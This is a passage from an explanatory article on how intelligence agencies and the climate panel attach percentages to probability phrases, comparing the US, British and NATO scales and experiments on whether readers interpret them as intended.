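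"Almost certain" averaged 7.98 out of 10 in YouGov's survey and 94 percent in Kucharski's quiz. Nearly half of YouGov's respondents gave it 9, so the rest averaged about 7. "Very unlikely" averaged 2.38 in the survey, while "highly unlikely" averaged 9 percent in the quiz. The public may be less consistent than people who seek out a probability quiz. But YouGov asked for likelihood on a scale of 0 to 10 rather than as a percentage, and some people may have treated the scale as a rating of strength. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to ask YouGov's respondents Kucharski's question.

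Kucharski's respondents also saw "likely" without context and had to imagine an event that would either happen or not. Estimates are often about amounts, such as the number of missiles a country will build, and "likely" can mean something different there. In *What is a "likely" amount?* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022), people called the most typical value "likely" even when its probability was low. If 300 missiles is the most probable total, a reader may accept it as the "likely" number although the chance of exactly 300 is only 10 percent.

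### What has held since 1977

The phrases still rank in the same order, and their averages have stayed at about the same level. Wark's survey allows a firmer comparison than the handbook's dots. The 2026 medians were 90 percent for "highly likely", 75 for "likely", 60 for "better than even" and 20 for "unlikely". These match the most common answers from Wark's analysts except on "likely", where the most common answer was 70. Respondents also still agree closely on "better than even", as Barclay and his colleagues found.

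The lopsidedness that Lichtenstein and Newman found in 1967 also appears in Kucharski's data, where the means for "likely" (72.6) and "unlikely" (19) add up to about 92 rather than 100. Mosteller and Youtz's halving rule works well for "highly". It predicts 86 for "highly likely", halfway from 72.6 to 100, and the observed mean was 85. For "highly unlikely" it predicts 9.5, half of 19, and the observed mean was 9.2. The rule works less well for the negative, since it puts "unlikely" at about 14 rather than 19.

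The "tremendous variation" of 1977 has persisted only for some phrases. Wicklin noted that quite a few of the NATO officers put "probable" below 50 percent, but at least nine in ten of Kucharski's respondents put it at 60 or higher. The officers may have given low figures because of their own views on the invasion in their test sentence. The newer surveys may therefore understate how much readers of a real report would disagree.

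Small surveys also showed differences that did not appear in a larger one. In the Illinois survey, the middle half of the answers covered a range twice as wide for "unlikely" as for "likely", but in Kucharski's data the middle 80 percent of answers spans 25 points for both. Although Kent listed "improbable" and "unlikely" as synonyms, the median for "improbable" was 10 in both surveys, half that for "unlikely".

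A gap that Kent and Wark ran into remains. Mother Jones' *We Need a Good Word for “Moderately Unlikely”* gives rough averages for 17 phrases that match the Reddit list and points out that none falls between 25 and 50 percent. Kucharski's additions include three phrases at 40 percent, but the middle 80 percent of answers for "could happen" and "might happen" runs from 15 to 60, so a writer who wants to convey a 35 percent chance still has no phrase that most readers will place near it.

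## The official scales of the United States, Britain and NATO

Until January 2015 the American intelligence agencies had no common table that put percentages beside probability phrases. In the 1970s, by Kent's account, the Defense Intelligence Agency printed his table inside the cover of its estimates. A similar chart appears in the agency's assessment of China's strategic forces dated 3 December 1974, and Arms Control Wonk's *Estimative Language, Then and Now* (2008) compares it with later practice. Drafters of National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) had no such chart and chose their words case by case.

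### Fifty words in the key judgments

In *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates* (2008), Rachel Kesselman, a graduate student at Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania, searched for 50 words in the key judgments of NIEs from the 1950s to the years after the attacks of September 2001. Key judgments are the summary conclusions that busy readers turn to first. Only 13 of the 50 words gave statistically significant results. Most appeared rarely, and word choice varied so much between decades that she found no consistent practice in 58 years.

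The most common word by far was "will", which appeared more than 700 times. Kesselman objected that intelligence analysts should never claim complete certainty, and Wark's analysts had most often read "will" as 100 percent. Her adviser, Kristan Wheaton, made the same point on his blog, Sources and Methods (2008), where he posted her chart of "will" below a speaker's admission that analysts "cannot claim certainty for our judgments".

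Her count doesn't prove that the analysts were overconfident. Some things that governments "will" do are close to certain, and some writers use "will" out of habit for anything they expect. To tell these apart, somebody would have to check how many of the 700 predictions came true, which Kent's office had found hard to do in the 1950s.

Kesselman proposed a list of seven grades, based on the published surveys and her own count: "remote" (1 to 15 percent), "highly unlikely" (16 to 30), "unlikely" (31 to 45), "chances a little better [or less] than even" (46 to 55), "likely" (56 to 70), "highly likely" (71 to 85) and "almost certain" (86 to 99). Unlike Kent's chart, the list has no gaps or overlaps in whole percentages. But its roughly equal bands fit ordinary usage badly at the lower end. Kucharski's respondents put "highly unlikely" at 9 percent on average, well below her band.

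She had little official research to build on. In Sources and Methods' *Part 1 -- Introduction* (2008), Wheaton wrote that scholars outside the agencies had studied the subject thoroughly, while a conference paper on it by Steve Rieber a couple of years earlier had cited only two studies from inside the agencies.

### The Iraq estimate and the page on language

By 2008 the agencies had at least begun to explain their vocabulary to readers, largely because of a badly mistaken NIE on Iraq's weapons programmes, issued in October 2002. It opened with "We judge", but the next sentence stated flatly that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". Kent would have called this an estimative statement in the form of a fact. Elsewhere, the estimate listed Iraq's possession of these weapons among the judgments in which the agencies had "high confidence". After the invasion of 2003, American inspectors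 found no stockpiles.

In July 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee concluded that the agencies had overstated most of the major key judgments or lacked the reporting to support them, and had not adequately explained their uncertainties to policymakers. That December Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which put a Director of National Intelligence over all the agencies. As ODNI's *Objectivity* recounts, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) had to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence was timely, objective, independent of politics and based on all available sources.

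A scale would have corrected only part of the Iraq error. Analysts who were 90 percent sure would have had to write that Baghdad "almost certainly" had the weapons, which would have shown readers that this was a judgment, but the judgment would still have been wrong.

The National Intelligence Council's 2007 estimates on Iraq, terrorism and Iran included a page headed "What We Mean When We Say". On it, the Council explained that "we judge", "we assess" and "we estimate" introduced a judgment, not a fact. "Probably", "likely", "very likely" and "almost certainly" all meant a better than even chance. "Unlikely" and "remote" meant a less than even chance, but not that the event would not happen. The Council used "might" and "may" when it could not assess the likelihood, generally because information was missing or fragmentary. Kent had published the same rule for the bare word "possible" in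 1964.

The page also addressed Kent's problem of how to describe an unlikely event whose consequences make it worth mentioning. It explained that the Council used "we cannot dismiss" or "we cannot rule out" in such cases. In February 1951, the drafters had similarly written that the possibility of an attack on Yugoslavia "cannot be overlooked", but they did not explain the phrase to readers.

A chart in the Iran estimate ranked seven terms from "remote" to "almost certainly", without numbers. The Council had explained in January 2007 that precise figures would imply more rigour than it intended. Readers could therefore see that "very likely" was stronger than "likely", but not whether "likely" began at 51 percent or at 70. In *Looking at the Fine Print*, Wheaton used the Iran estimate to argue that the agencies needed a shared, standardised vocabulary.

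Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, issued the first version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, on analytic standards, on 21 June 2007. It prohibited analysts from distorting information to support a policy, a rule highlighted in the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*. This version had no table of percentages either.

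### Directive 203

A later Director, James Clapper, signed a new version of the directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), on 2 January 2015. It covers every American intelligence agency and every kind of analytic product, whereas Kent had hoped to bind only the NIEs. Analysts must use one of two sets of terms whenever they express likelihood.

| "Likely" set | "Probable" set | Band |
|---|---|---|
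| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable (improbably) | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable (probably) | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain(ly) | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The seven grades are the same as those in the 2007 chart, with numbers added. ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix terms from the two sets, and any product that mixes them must carry a disclaimer that the terms indicate the same probability. Otherwise, a reader who finds "likely" in one paragraph and "probable" in the next may look for a difference that the writer didn't intend.

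Neighbouring bands share an edge, so a 20 percent chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely", and an 80 percent chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Each overlap is a single point, but every shared edge is a multiple of 5, and most people who put a number on a phrase give a multiple of 5. Analysts will therefore often have to choose between two terms for the same estimate.

The bands below 50 percent mirror those above it, which removes the mismatch in Kent's chart between "probable" and "probably not". "There will probably be no attack" and "an attack is improbable" now give the same odds. But the scale matches ordinary speech less well, because respondents in the surveys since 1967 have placed "unlikely" much further from even than "likely". At least half of Kucharski's respondents put "unlikely" at 20 percent or less, and 20 percent is the bottom of the official band. Someone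 without the table will tend to read "unlikely" as a smaller chance than an analyst following the directive meant.

In a March 2026 report, analysts judged that even a large American assault would be "unlikely" to oust Iran's ruling establishment. If they followed the directive, they put the chance of success between 20 and 45 percent. Newspaper readers saw the word without the table, and many must have thought the assault had almost no chance of succeeding.

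A separate rule bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The 2007 Iran estimate combined the two in its sentence on imported fissile material, where a reader could easily take "low confidence" to weaken "probably". An analyst would now write that Iran has probably imported some material and explain in the next sentence that the evidence is thin.

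ODNI also asks analysts to address the timing and nature of an event along with its likelihood, so that others can later check the judgment's accuracy. It also says analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to lower their risk of being wrong, which is close to Kent's complaint about the "poets".

Practice has lagged behind the official standards. Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts use a wide variety of words to express uncertainty, but not every phrase on the official lists, and that they may give some of the listed phrases their own meanings. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2023) reported that during the Covid-19 pandemic new analysts at four military organisations, including the Office of Naval Intelligence and Cyber Command, got no training in the directive's standards. Cyber Command also had no internal programme for reviewing its reports against them.

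A critic in The Cipher Brief called the scale "restrictive and cumbersome". The critic argued that the best intelligence often reaches the customer in an email or a phone call, where nobody consults seven grades, and that debates over "likely" against "very likely" add nothing the customer needs. Analysts, the critic wrote, are "quite unlikely (yes, less than 30 percent of the time)" to use the scale. The critic was deliberately using the table but got the figure wrong, since the directive defines "unlikely" as 20 to 45 percent.

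Some senior officials deliberately avoided the vocabulary. Eassom (2019) reposted one official's drafting rules for *Global Trends*, the National Intelligence Council's report on the long-term future. The rules banned "we assess" and "probably". Writers were to use "will" for any shade of likely and "won't" for any shade of unlikely, because the official wanted the report to be "visibly wrong" if it was wrong, so that people could ask why. The rule makes errors easy to spot, but it turns both a 55 percent chance and a 95 percent chance into "will". When a "will" fails, readers can't tell whether the writer judged badly or made a sound forecast that was close to even.

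The scale hasn't changed since 2015. ODNI's later amendments strengthened the position of its ombuds, who handles complaints about bias and politicisation, and required annual training for analysts. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a page the office has since archived, still lists Directive 203, under a notice that the agencies' policies are "under review for compliance with Executive direction".

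### The British Yardstick

British defence planners had put numbers to their phrases before the Americans did, but very crudely. The magazine Foreknowledge (2012) reprinted the scale the Ministry of Defence used for a 2010 study of global trends. "Will" meant a chance above 90 percent, "likely" or "probably" meant 60 to 90, "may" or "possibly" meant 10 to 60, and "unlikely" or "improbable" meant less than 10.

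The band for "may" covers half the scale and crosses the midpoint. A planner who read that a state "may" collapse could not tell whether the writers thought the odds were eight to one against or slightly in favour. Kent had used these words where nobody could give odds. The Ministry also used them where its writers did have odds, such as 25 percent, so readers lost that information. Its "unlikely" also meant far lower odds than anybody else's, under 10 percent compared with 20 to 45 percent in Directive 203.

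The Ministry's intelligence doctrine of 2011 had a finer scale with six grades, including "realistic possibility" for 25 to 50 percent. The current scale comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the official responsible for analytical standards across the British agencies. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*, published on 24 March 2025, gives the PHIA Probability Yardstick as follows.

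| Phrase | Band |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10 to about 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25 to about 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | about 55 to about 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80 to about 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95 to just under 100% |

Neighbouring bands on the British scale are separated by gaps of about five points, so they do not share edges. Every multiple of 5 percent falls in exactly one band except 50 percent, which has no phrase. "Realistic possibility" stops just short of 50 and "likely" starts at about 55, so the analyst has to decide which way the evidence leans. Directive 203 and NATO's scale both allow an even chance.

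The Yardstick has no term for an even chance, so analysts can't use one to avoid a question, as officials sometimes suspect they do. But some questions really are that balanced, and an analyst with no leaning must either invent one or go outside the official vocabulary. PHIA's common standards for the agencies permit other probability wording if the analyst states and explains its meaning.

"Realistic possibility" is the sort of phrase that Kent forbade, though the Yardstick supplies the odds that he found missing. People who read the phrase without the Yardstick can misread it. The median answer in Kucharski's quiz was above 50%, while the Yardstick puts the phrase below 50%.

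The UK government states that its terms and ranges draw on academic research and match an average reader's understanding in context as closely as possible. Kucharski's figures support this for the upper half of the Yardstick. The average for "likely" (73 percent) is inside its band, and the averages for "highly likely" (85) and "almost certain" (94) are in or very near theirs. The lower half fits worse. The average for "unlikely" was 19 percent, below its band, and "highly unlikely" and "remote chance" had the same median, 5 percent, although the Yardstick grades them differently.

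The government also says it prefers words because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55 percent might look too precise. This is a fair reason to avoid "55 percent" but not "55 to 75 percent", which is what "likely" means on the Yardstick and is no more precise than the word. According to the guidance, a fixed list also stops analysts from writing that if one thing were to occur, another "might happen", which implies a judgment without making clear what it is.

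The Yardstick reached a wide public through the war in Ukraine. Defence Intelligence, the Ministry of Defence's intelligence arm, tweeted President Putin's invasion plan the week before Russian forces crossed the border, and went on publishing regular assessments. It later explained why it kept writing "unlikely" and "realistic possibility", and included a graphic of the Yardstick, so the public could look up the same key that ministers had.

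### NATO's five bands

NATO needs a scale that officers from many countries can use in a second language, and it chose a short one. The draft of its *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* sent to member states for ratification has five grades: "highly likely" for more than 90 percent, "likely" for 60 to 90, "even chance" for 40 to 60, "unlikely" for 10 to 40, and "highly unlikely" for less than 10. It has as many grades as Kent's chart, and each is at least as wide as most of the American and British ones. A single term covers the lowest probabilities, so users don't have to remember whether "remote" is less likely than "highly unlikely".

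The same chapter contains an older vocabulary without percentages. Before analysts draw any conclusion, they grade each item with a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. The credibility grades are 1 ("completely credible"), 2 ("probably true"), 3 ("possibly true"), 4 ("doubtful"), 5 ("improbable") and 6 ("truth cannot be judged"). A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. Kent had complained that attachés' grade of 3 meant "possibly true", and NATO still uses that wording. He accepted "doubtful" and "improbable" as synonyms, but NATO treats them as separate grades.

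The broad bands cause trouble when national reports feed into allied ones. An analyst who puts the chance of an offensive at 85 percent writes "highly likely" on the British Yardstick, "very likely" under Directive 203 and only "likely" in a NATO assessment. The British "highly likely" stops at about 90 percent and NATO's begins above it, so a staff officer who copies the phrase from a British report into a NATO one strengthens the judgment without noticing. The risk is practical because *JDP 2-00*, the British armed forces' intelligence doctrine, tells its readers to use it alongside NATO's.

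Outsiders can no longer check whether NATO has revised its bands. A standards catalogue lists the 6 June 2016 edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* as inactive. The current edition of the parent volume, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence, Counter-Intelligence and Security* (2020), is marked restricted.

### A 30 percent forecast and a 52 percent forecast

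The next table sets the official scales beside Kent's chart, with phrases of roughly equal strength on the same line.

| Kent's chart (1964) | Ministry of Defence (2010) | Directive 203 (2015) | NATO (2016) | Probability Yardstick (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, 87–99 | Will, over 90 | Almost certain / nearly certain, 95–99 | Highly likely, over 90 | Almost certain, 95 to under 100 |
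| – | – | Very likely / highly probable, 80–95 | – | Highly likely, 80–90 |
| Probable, 63–87 | Likely / probably, 60–90 | Likely / probable, 55–80 | Likely, 60–90 | Likely or probable, 55–75 |
| Chances about even, 40–60 | May / possibly, 10–60 | Roughly even chance / odds, 45–55 | Even chance, 40–60 | – |
| – | May / possibly, 10–60 | – | – | Realistic possibility, 40 to under 50 |
| Probably not, 20–40 | May / possibly, 10–60 | Unlikely / improbable, 20–45 | Unlikely, 10–40 | Unlikely, 25–35 |
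| – | – | Very unlikely / highly improbable, 5–20 | – | Highly unlikely, 10–20 |
| Almost certainly not, 2–12 | Unlikely / improbable, under 10 | Almost no chance / remote, 1–5 | Highly unlikely, under 10 | Remote chance, over 0 to 5 |

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack on an air base at 30 percent and the chance that a ceasefire elsewhere will last the year at 52 percent.

| Scale | 30 percent | 52 percent |
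|---|---|---|
| Kent's chart | Probably not | Chances about even |
| Kesselman's list | Highly unlikely | Chances a little better than even |
| Ministry of Defence, 2010 | May / possibly | May / possibly |
| Directive 203 | Unlikely | Roughly even chance |
| NATO | Unlikely | Even chance |
| Probability Yardstick | Unlikely | No phrase |

The three scales of the last decade all call the attack "unlikely", but each gives the word a different range. The commander can disperse $100 million worth of aircraft for $20 million, so moving them makes sense if the chance of attack is above 20 percent. The Yardstick's "unlikely" is at least about 25 percent, so he should move them. The American range starts at 20 percent, so even at the bottom of it, moving them costs no more than the expected loss. NATO's "unlikely" runs from 10 to 40 percent, an expected loss of $10 million to $40 million, so he can't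 tell from the word what to do. If he had the Ministry's 2010 scale in mind, he would read "unlikely" as less than 10 percent and leave the aircraft where they are.

Under the British doctrine of 2011, this attack would have been a "realistic possibility", since the band for that phrase began at 25 percent. When PHIA narrowed the band, the wording for a 30 percent danger changed from a phrase that emphasizes that the attack might come to one that emphasizes that it might not. An official used to the older wording might think the danger had receded.

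The scales differ in how they treat the ceasefire, which has a 52 percent chance. Under Directive 203 and NATO's doctrine, the analyst can report an even chance, which won't mislead readers much. A British analyst must round up to "likely", which can suggest a chance as high as 75 percent, or down to "realistic possibility", which suggests that the ceasefire will probably fail. The Ministry's old scale uses the same term for the ceasefire and the attack.

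Two drafters with 55 and 85 percent in mind could once have both accepted "likely", but they would need different phrases on any of the three current scales.

### Confidence levels

The confidence behind a judgment can affect a decision even when the odds are identical. Suppose one analyst's 30 percent rests on years of watching the enemy's air force, and another's on a single unverified report. A commander who must decide tonight should treat the two estimates alike, because the expected loss is the same. If he can wait a day for new photographs, waiting is worth more when the estimate rests on the single report, because the photographs are more likely to change it.

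Under the American directive, analysts should explain how confident they are in the basis for a judgment. Their confidence may rest on factors such as the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their understanding of the topic. But the directive doesn't define "high", "moderate" or "low". According to a paper by the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains American intelligence officers, the agencies have struggled to apply the guidance because of this omission. After years of debate, revised rules and trial and error, they still had more questions than answers, and the paper considers whether they should use confidence levels at all.

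The explanatory page of 2007 defined three levels of confidence. High confidence generally meant that the information was good or that the nature of the question allowed a solid judgment, though the Council warned that such judgments could still be wrong. Moderate confidence meant that the information was plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for the top rating. Low confidence meant that the information was questionable or too fragmentary, or that there were serious concerns about the sources.

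NATO's definitions are similar. High confidence requires good information from several means of collection and the possibility of a clear judgment. Confidence is moderate when the evidence is open to several interpretations, and low when the information is fragmentary or comes from dubious collectors.

The British method is more elaborate. Analysts use an evaluation tool to rate the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. They then write a statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. Volatility matters because the rating also reflects how easily the judgment could change. An analyst with excellent evidence on a rapidly collapsing government could have high confidence by NATO's definition but only moderate confidence by the British one. Of the three methods, the British one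 gives readers the most to act on, because the statement identifies the missing evidence, which a rating of "moderate confidence" alone does not.

### What the governments kept from Kent

The official scales keep Kent's basic design of a few grades, each with a range of percentages and a plain phrase. In them, "likely" and "probable" mean the same thing, as they did for Kent. Directive 203 and the Yardstick have two more grades than his scale, "very likely" and its opposite, which narrow the grades at the ends. "Almost certain" began at 87 percent in Kent's scale and begins at 95 in these two. An officer in Kent's article called a new airfield "almost certainly" military when the odds were about 90 percent. Today he would have to write "very likely" in an American report, "highly likely" in a British one, and "likely" in a NATO one.

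Modern analysts work under nearly the same restraints that Kent considered intolerable. Most of the synonyms in his table are gone, including "chances a little better than even", which let a writer indicate that an event was slightly more likely than not.

Kent listed "we believe" as a synonym for "probable", but the phrase no longer expresses odds. Under the Council's page of 2007, verbs like this only signal a judgment, so "we assess that an attack is likely" contains one probability and not two. None of the governments explained why they stopped attaching Kent's odds to the verb alone, but survey respondents disagreed widely about "believe", which is a good reason to do so. The drawback is that "we assess that the programme has stopped" gives no odds unless the analyst adds a phrase from the scale.

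Of these changes, the disappearance of "possible" would have bothered Kent most. In 2007 the Council still used "may" and "might" for events whose likelihood it could not estimate, but Directive 203 has no term for such events, and the British guidance treats "might" as a fault.

An analyst with almost no evidence is supposed to choose a band and attach a low confidence level. That is awkward for a question like whether a foreign government will someday lengthen a runway, when the government itself may not have decided. An analyst who writes "roughly even chance, low confidence" is giving a probability of 45 to 55 percent to something they might equally well have put at 15 percent. NATO's officers can grade a report as "truth cannot be judged", but they have no such grade for a forecast. American officials still use the old words. In the August 2026 assessments of Russia they used "could",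 which has no band on any of the current scales.

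## Experiments on whether readers follow a scale

A scale works only if its readers apply it. The NATO officers in the 1977 handbook knew Kent's scale but did not follow it. In later experiments, psychologists gave people sentences from real reports, showed some of them the official table, and counted how many of their numerical interpretations fell within the official ranges. Much of this work concerns climate science, where, as in intelligence, a committee agrees on a phrase that outsiders have to interpret.

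### The climate panel's phrases

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses seven phrases for probability. "Virtually certain" means more than 99 percent, "very likely" more than 90, "likely" more than 66, "about as likely as not" 33 to 66, "unlikely" less than 33, "very unlikely" less than 10 and "exceptionally unlikely" less than 1. Some of these ranges include others, so a 95 percent chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

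Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60 percent of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report and gave a best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest figures they could have meant. One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the panel's table at any time by clicking a button. The rest saw a range printed beside the phrase in every sentence.

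When the sentences contained no numbers, 53 percent of the best estimates fell outside the panel's bands. Printing the range in the sentence cut that share to 41 percent. Giving people a button that opened a table of the bands helped only slightly. For the four main phrases, 6 percent of the ranges that people gave lay wholly inside the panel's band when they had no table, and 13.5 percent did when they could open it.

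The errors were mostly towards 50 percent. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent. The median for "very unlikely" was 33 percent, the same as for "unlikely", so a typical reader could not tell the panel's one-in-ten risks from its one-in-three risks. When the ranges were printed, the medians fell to 17 percent for "very unlikely" and 24 percent for "unlikely".

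Part of this might come from the test sentences. To get enough examples of the low-probability phrases, the researchers rewrote four of the panel's sentences, which produced some double negatives, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who misses the second negative will give a high number. But the researchers found no systematic differences among sentences that used the same phrase, so the double negatives are probably not the main cause.

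Budescu's group repeated the test in a much larger survey, which *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises. The survey had almost 11,000 valid responses, across 25 samples and 17 languages. In every sample, the public read the panel's phrases as closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. The table shows how many estimates agreed with the panel's bands.

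| Phrase | Panel's band | Agreed when readers could consult the table | Agreed when the sentence included the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | over 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | over 90% | 19% | 37% |

Printing the range nearly doubled agreement on the two extreme phrases, yet most readers still gave a number outside it. One reason may be that the panel writes ranges such as "greater than 66%", which give only one end. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people gave less central answers when the range had both ends, as in "66–100%". A later study by Budescu's group found that people's figures for the climate phrases also varied with their ideology and their attitudes to the environment, which the Illinois experiment had not shown.

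The table had almost no effect, mainly because people rarely looked at it; respondents in the international survey opened it about one time in eight. In another of the group's surveys, 21 percent of best estimates fell within the scale's ranges when people had no table, 19 percent when they had one, and 30 percent when the sentences included the ranges.

Translation makes the problem worse. *Lost in translation?* compared British and Chinese readers and found that the Chinese readers' interpretations of the panel's phrases differed much more from the official meanings and varied more from person to person. Budescu reports that including numerical ranges in the sentence brought the interpretations of readers of different languages closer together, as one would expect, since "greater than 90%" needs no translating.

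Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting on the international survey for SciDev.Net, quoted N. H. Ravindranath, who had helped draft the panel's summary on mitigation. Ravindranath saw no reason for change, since policymakers from 195 countries had understood the descriptions and none had "raised any serious objection". The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood, because people who misread a phrase usually don't know that they have. Kent's Board raised no objection to "serious possibility" either, though its members' odds ran from 20 to 80 percent.

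### Intelligence statements in four formats

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test on the American intelligence scale in Directive 203. Their 924 participants, just over half of them Australian, had signed up to hear about a research project. Each read eight statements from American intelligence reports, such as one that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate, and gave lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers meant.

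The researchers varied how people could find the official meaning of each phrase. In the control group, the statements had no numbers. A second group could click a link to the full table. A third group could see the range by moving the mouse over the phrase. The fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

The researchers scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the person's range and the official band by the total range the two covered. Suppose a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent, and the official band is 5 to 20 percent. The two share the 10 points from 5 to 15 and together cover the 19 points from 1 to 20, so the score is 10 divided by 19, or 53 percent.

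| Format | Average overlap with the official band | Best estimates inside the band |
|---|---|---|
| No numbers | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only the brackets made a large difference. About half the people with a link or a mouse-over feature never used it, although the instructions mentioned it. Those who used the link opened it for only two of the eight statements on average, and their overlap was 44 percent, far below that of the people who saw brackets. A policymaker with many reports to read is unlikely to turn to an explanatory page more often than volunteers in an experiment about probability.

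Even with no help, readers matched Directive 203 much better than Budescu's respondents had matched the climate panel's scale. The respondents and subjects differed, but the scales probably explain much of the gap. The directive defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent, close to what most people mean by the word, while the panel's "very likely" starts at 90 percent.

"Unlikely" had the lowest overlap of the four phrases tested. Across all the formats, people's best estimates averaged 29 percent for "unlikely" and 73 percent for "likely", both further from 50 than the midpoints of their official bands. Answers also varied more for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", with a standard deviation of about 21 points, than for "likely" and "very likely", with about 13.

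The brackets test is easier than it looks, because a participant who reads "very unlikely (05–20%)" can copy the answer when asked for the intended meaning of "very unlikely". Yet about one best estimate in five fell outside the printed range. Some people were careless, and some may have been reporting their own opinion of Afghanistan. No format can remove such errors, so the 82 percent of estimates that fell within the range may be near the highest share possible.

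### Words, numbers or both

If readers rely on the numerical range, the phrase may be unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this with 1,202 people from Canada and the United States, using the five-grade NATO scale. Participants saw the scale first and could look at it again before answering. Each then read one forecast by an intelligence analyst about 1,000 displaced civilians in danger. Some read that it was "likely" that half the civilians would survive, some that there was a "60% - 90% chance", and some saw the word followed by the range. Others got "unlikely", or the range for it. For half of the participants, the forecast was about half the civilians dying instead of surviving.

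| Format | Best estimates inside NATO's band | Answered exactly 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 23% |
| Word and range | 69% | 5.5% |
| Range only | 69% | 2.6% |

Adding the word to the range made no difference. When forecasts used only words, readers barely distinguished "likely" from "unlikely", even though they had looked at NATO's scale minutes earlier. The median answer for each was about 50 percent.

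Much of this came from people who answered 50. Researchers suspect that "fifty-fifty" often means "I don't know". When Mandel and Irwin excluded those people, the medians for the two words moved into the official bands, though answers were still closer to 50 than those of people who had seen only numbers. About 11 percent of the word-only group gave figures very close to 50 for their lowest, best and highest estimates. Mandel and Irwin think some of these people cannot turn a probability phrase into a number, although as a group they were no worse at arithmetic than the rest.

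The scenario may have exaggerated the problem. The forecast was that *half* the civilians would survive, and a hurried reader could take "half" as the answer to a question about a percentage. Unlike a word, a printed "60% - 90%" would prevent that mistake. Wintle's participants, whose statements contained no number like "half", gave "likely" and "unlikely" very different probabilities. The exact share of fifty-fifty answers is therefore weak evidence of how often policymakers would answer the same way.

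The comparison between formats holds up better. Mandel and Irwin measured agreement in three ways, and in all three the word alone did worst and the other two formats tied. One of the measures corrected a fault in the overlap score that Wintle's team used. Under that score, somebody who takes NATO's "even chance" (40 to 60 percent) to mean 45 to 55 scores only 50 percent, although the whole answer is inside the band. Mandel and Irwin's version gives that answer 100 percent. When they re-scored Wintle's data this way, agreement rose in every format, and the bracket format still scored highest.

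They also checked whether seeing the percentages in a scale helps people who then read only the words. Half of the word-only group had seen NATO's full table, and the other half had seen just the five phrases in order. The two halves' best estimates were equally far from the official meanings. This suggests that putting a table at the front of a report does little to help readers who find only words in the body. People who chose to look at the scale again before answering did better, but still worse than those who had numbers in the forecast itself.

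### Building a scale from readers' answers

An organisation could fit its scale to how readers already understand the words, instead of trying to get readers to follow the scale. Wark proposed this in 1964, when he turned analysts' most common answers into ranges. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) developed a more careful method in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* and tested the resulting scale on people who had not helped to make it.

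One method uses a membership function, which scores how well each probability fits a phrase, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Unlike a single average, the function can show that "unlikely" fits 25 percent well, 40 percent poorly and 80 percent not at all.

Ho and colleagues built the functions for the climate phrases from three answers per person: the lowest, best and highest probability that a phrase could mean. Each function is a triangle, with a score of 1 at the best figure that falls in a straight line to 0 at the lowest and highest.

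In an invented example, Reader A takes "very unlikely" to mean 0 to 20 percent, with 10 as the best figure, and "unlikely" to mean 10 to 50 percent, with 30 as the best. Reader B takes "very unlikely" to mean 0 to 30 percent, with 10 as the best, and "unlikely" to mean 10 to 40 percent, with 20 as the best. At 15 percent, Reader A's score for "very unlikely" is (20 − 15) ÷ (20 − 10), or 0.5.

| Probability | "Very unlikely": A | B | Average | "Unlikely": A | B | Average |
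|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

On average, the two readers think "very unlikely" fits better at 15 percent and "unlikely" fits better at 20 percent. The two averages cross at about 17 percent, so the boundary between the bands goes there. Repeating this for every pair of neighbouring phrases produces a scale without gaps or overlaps.

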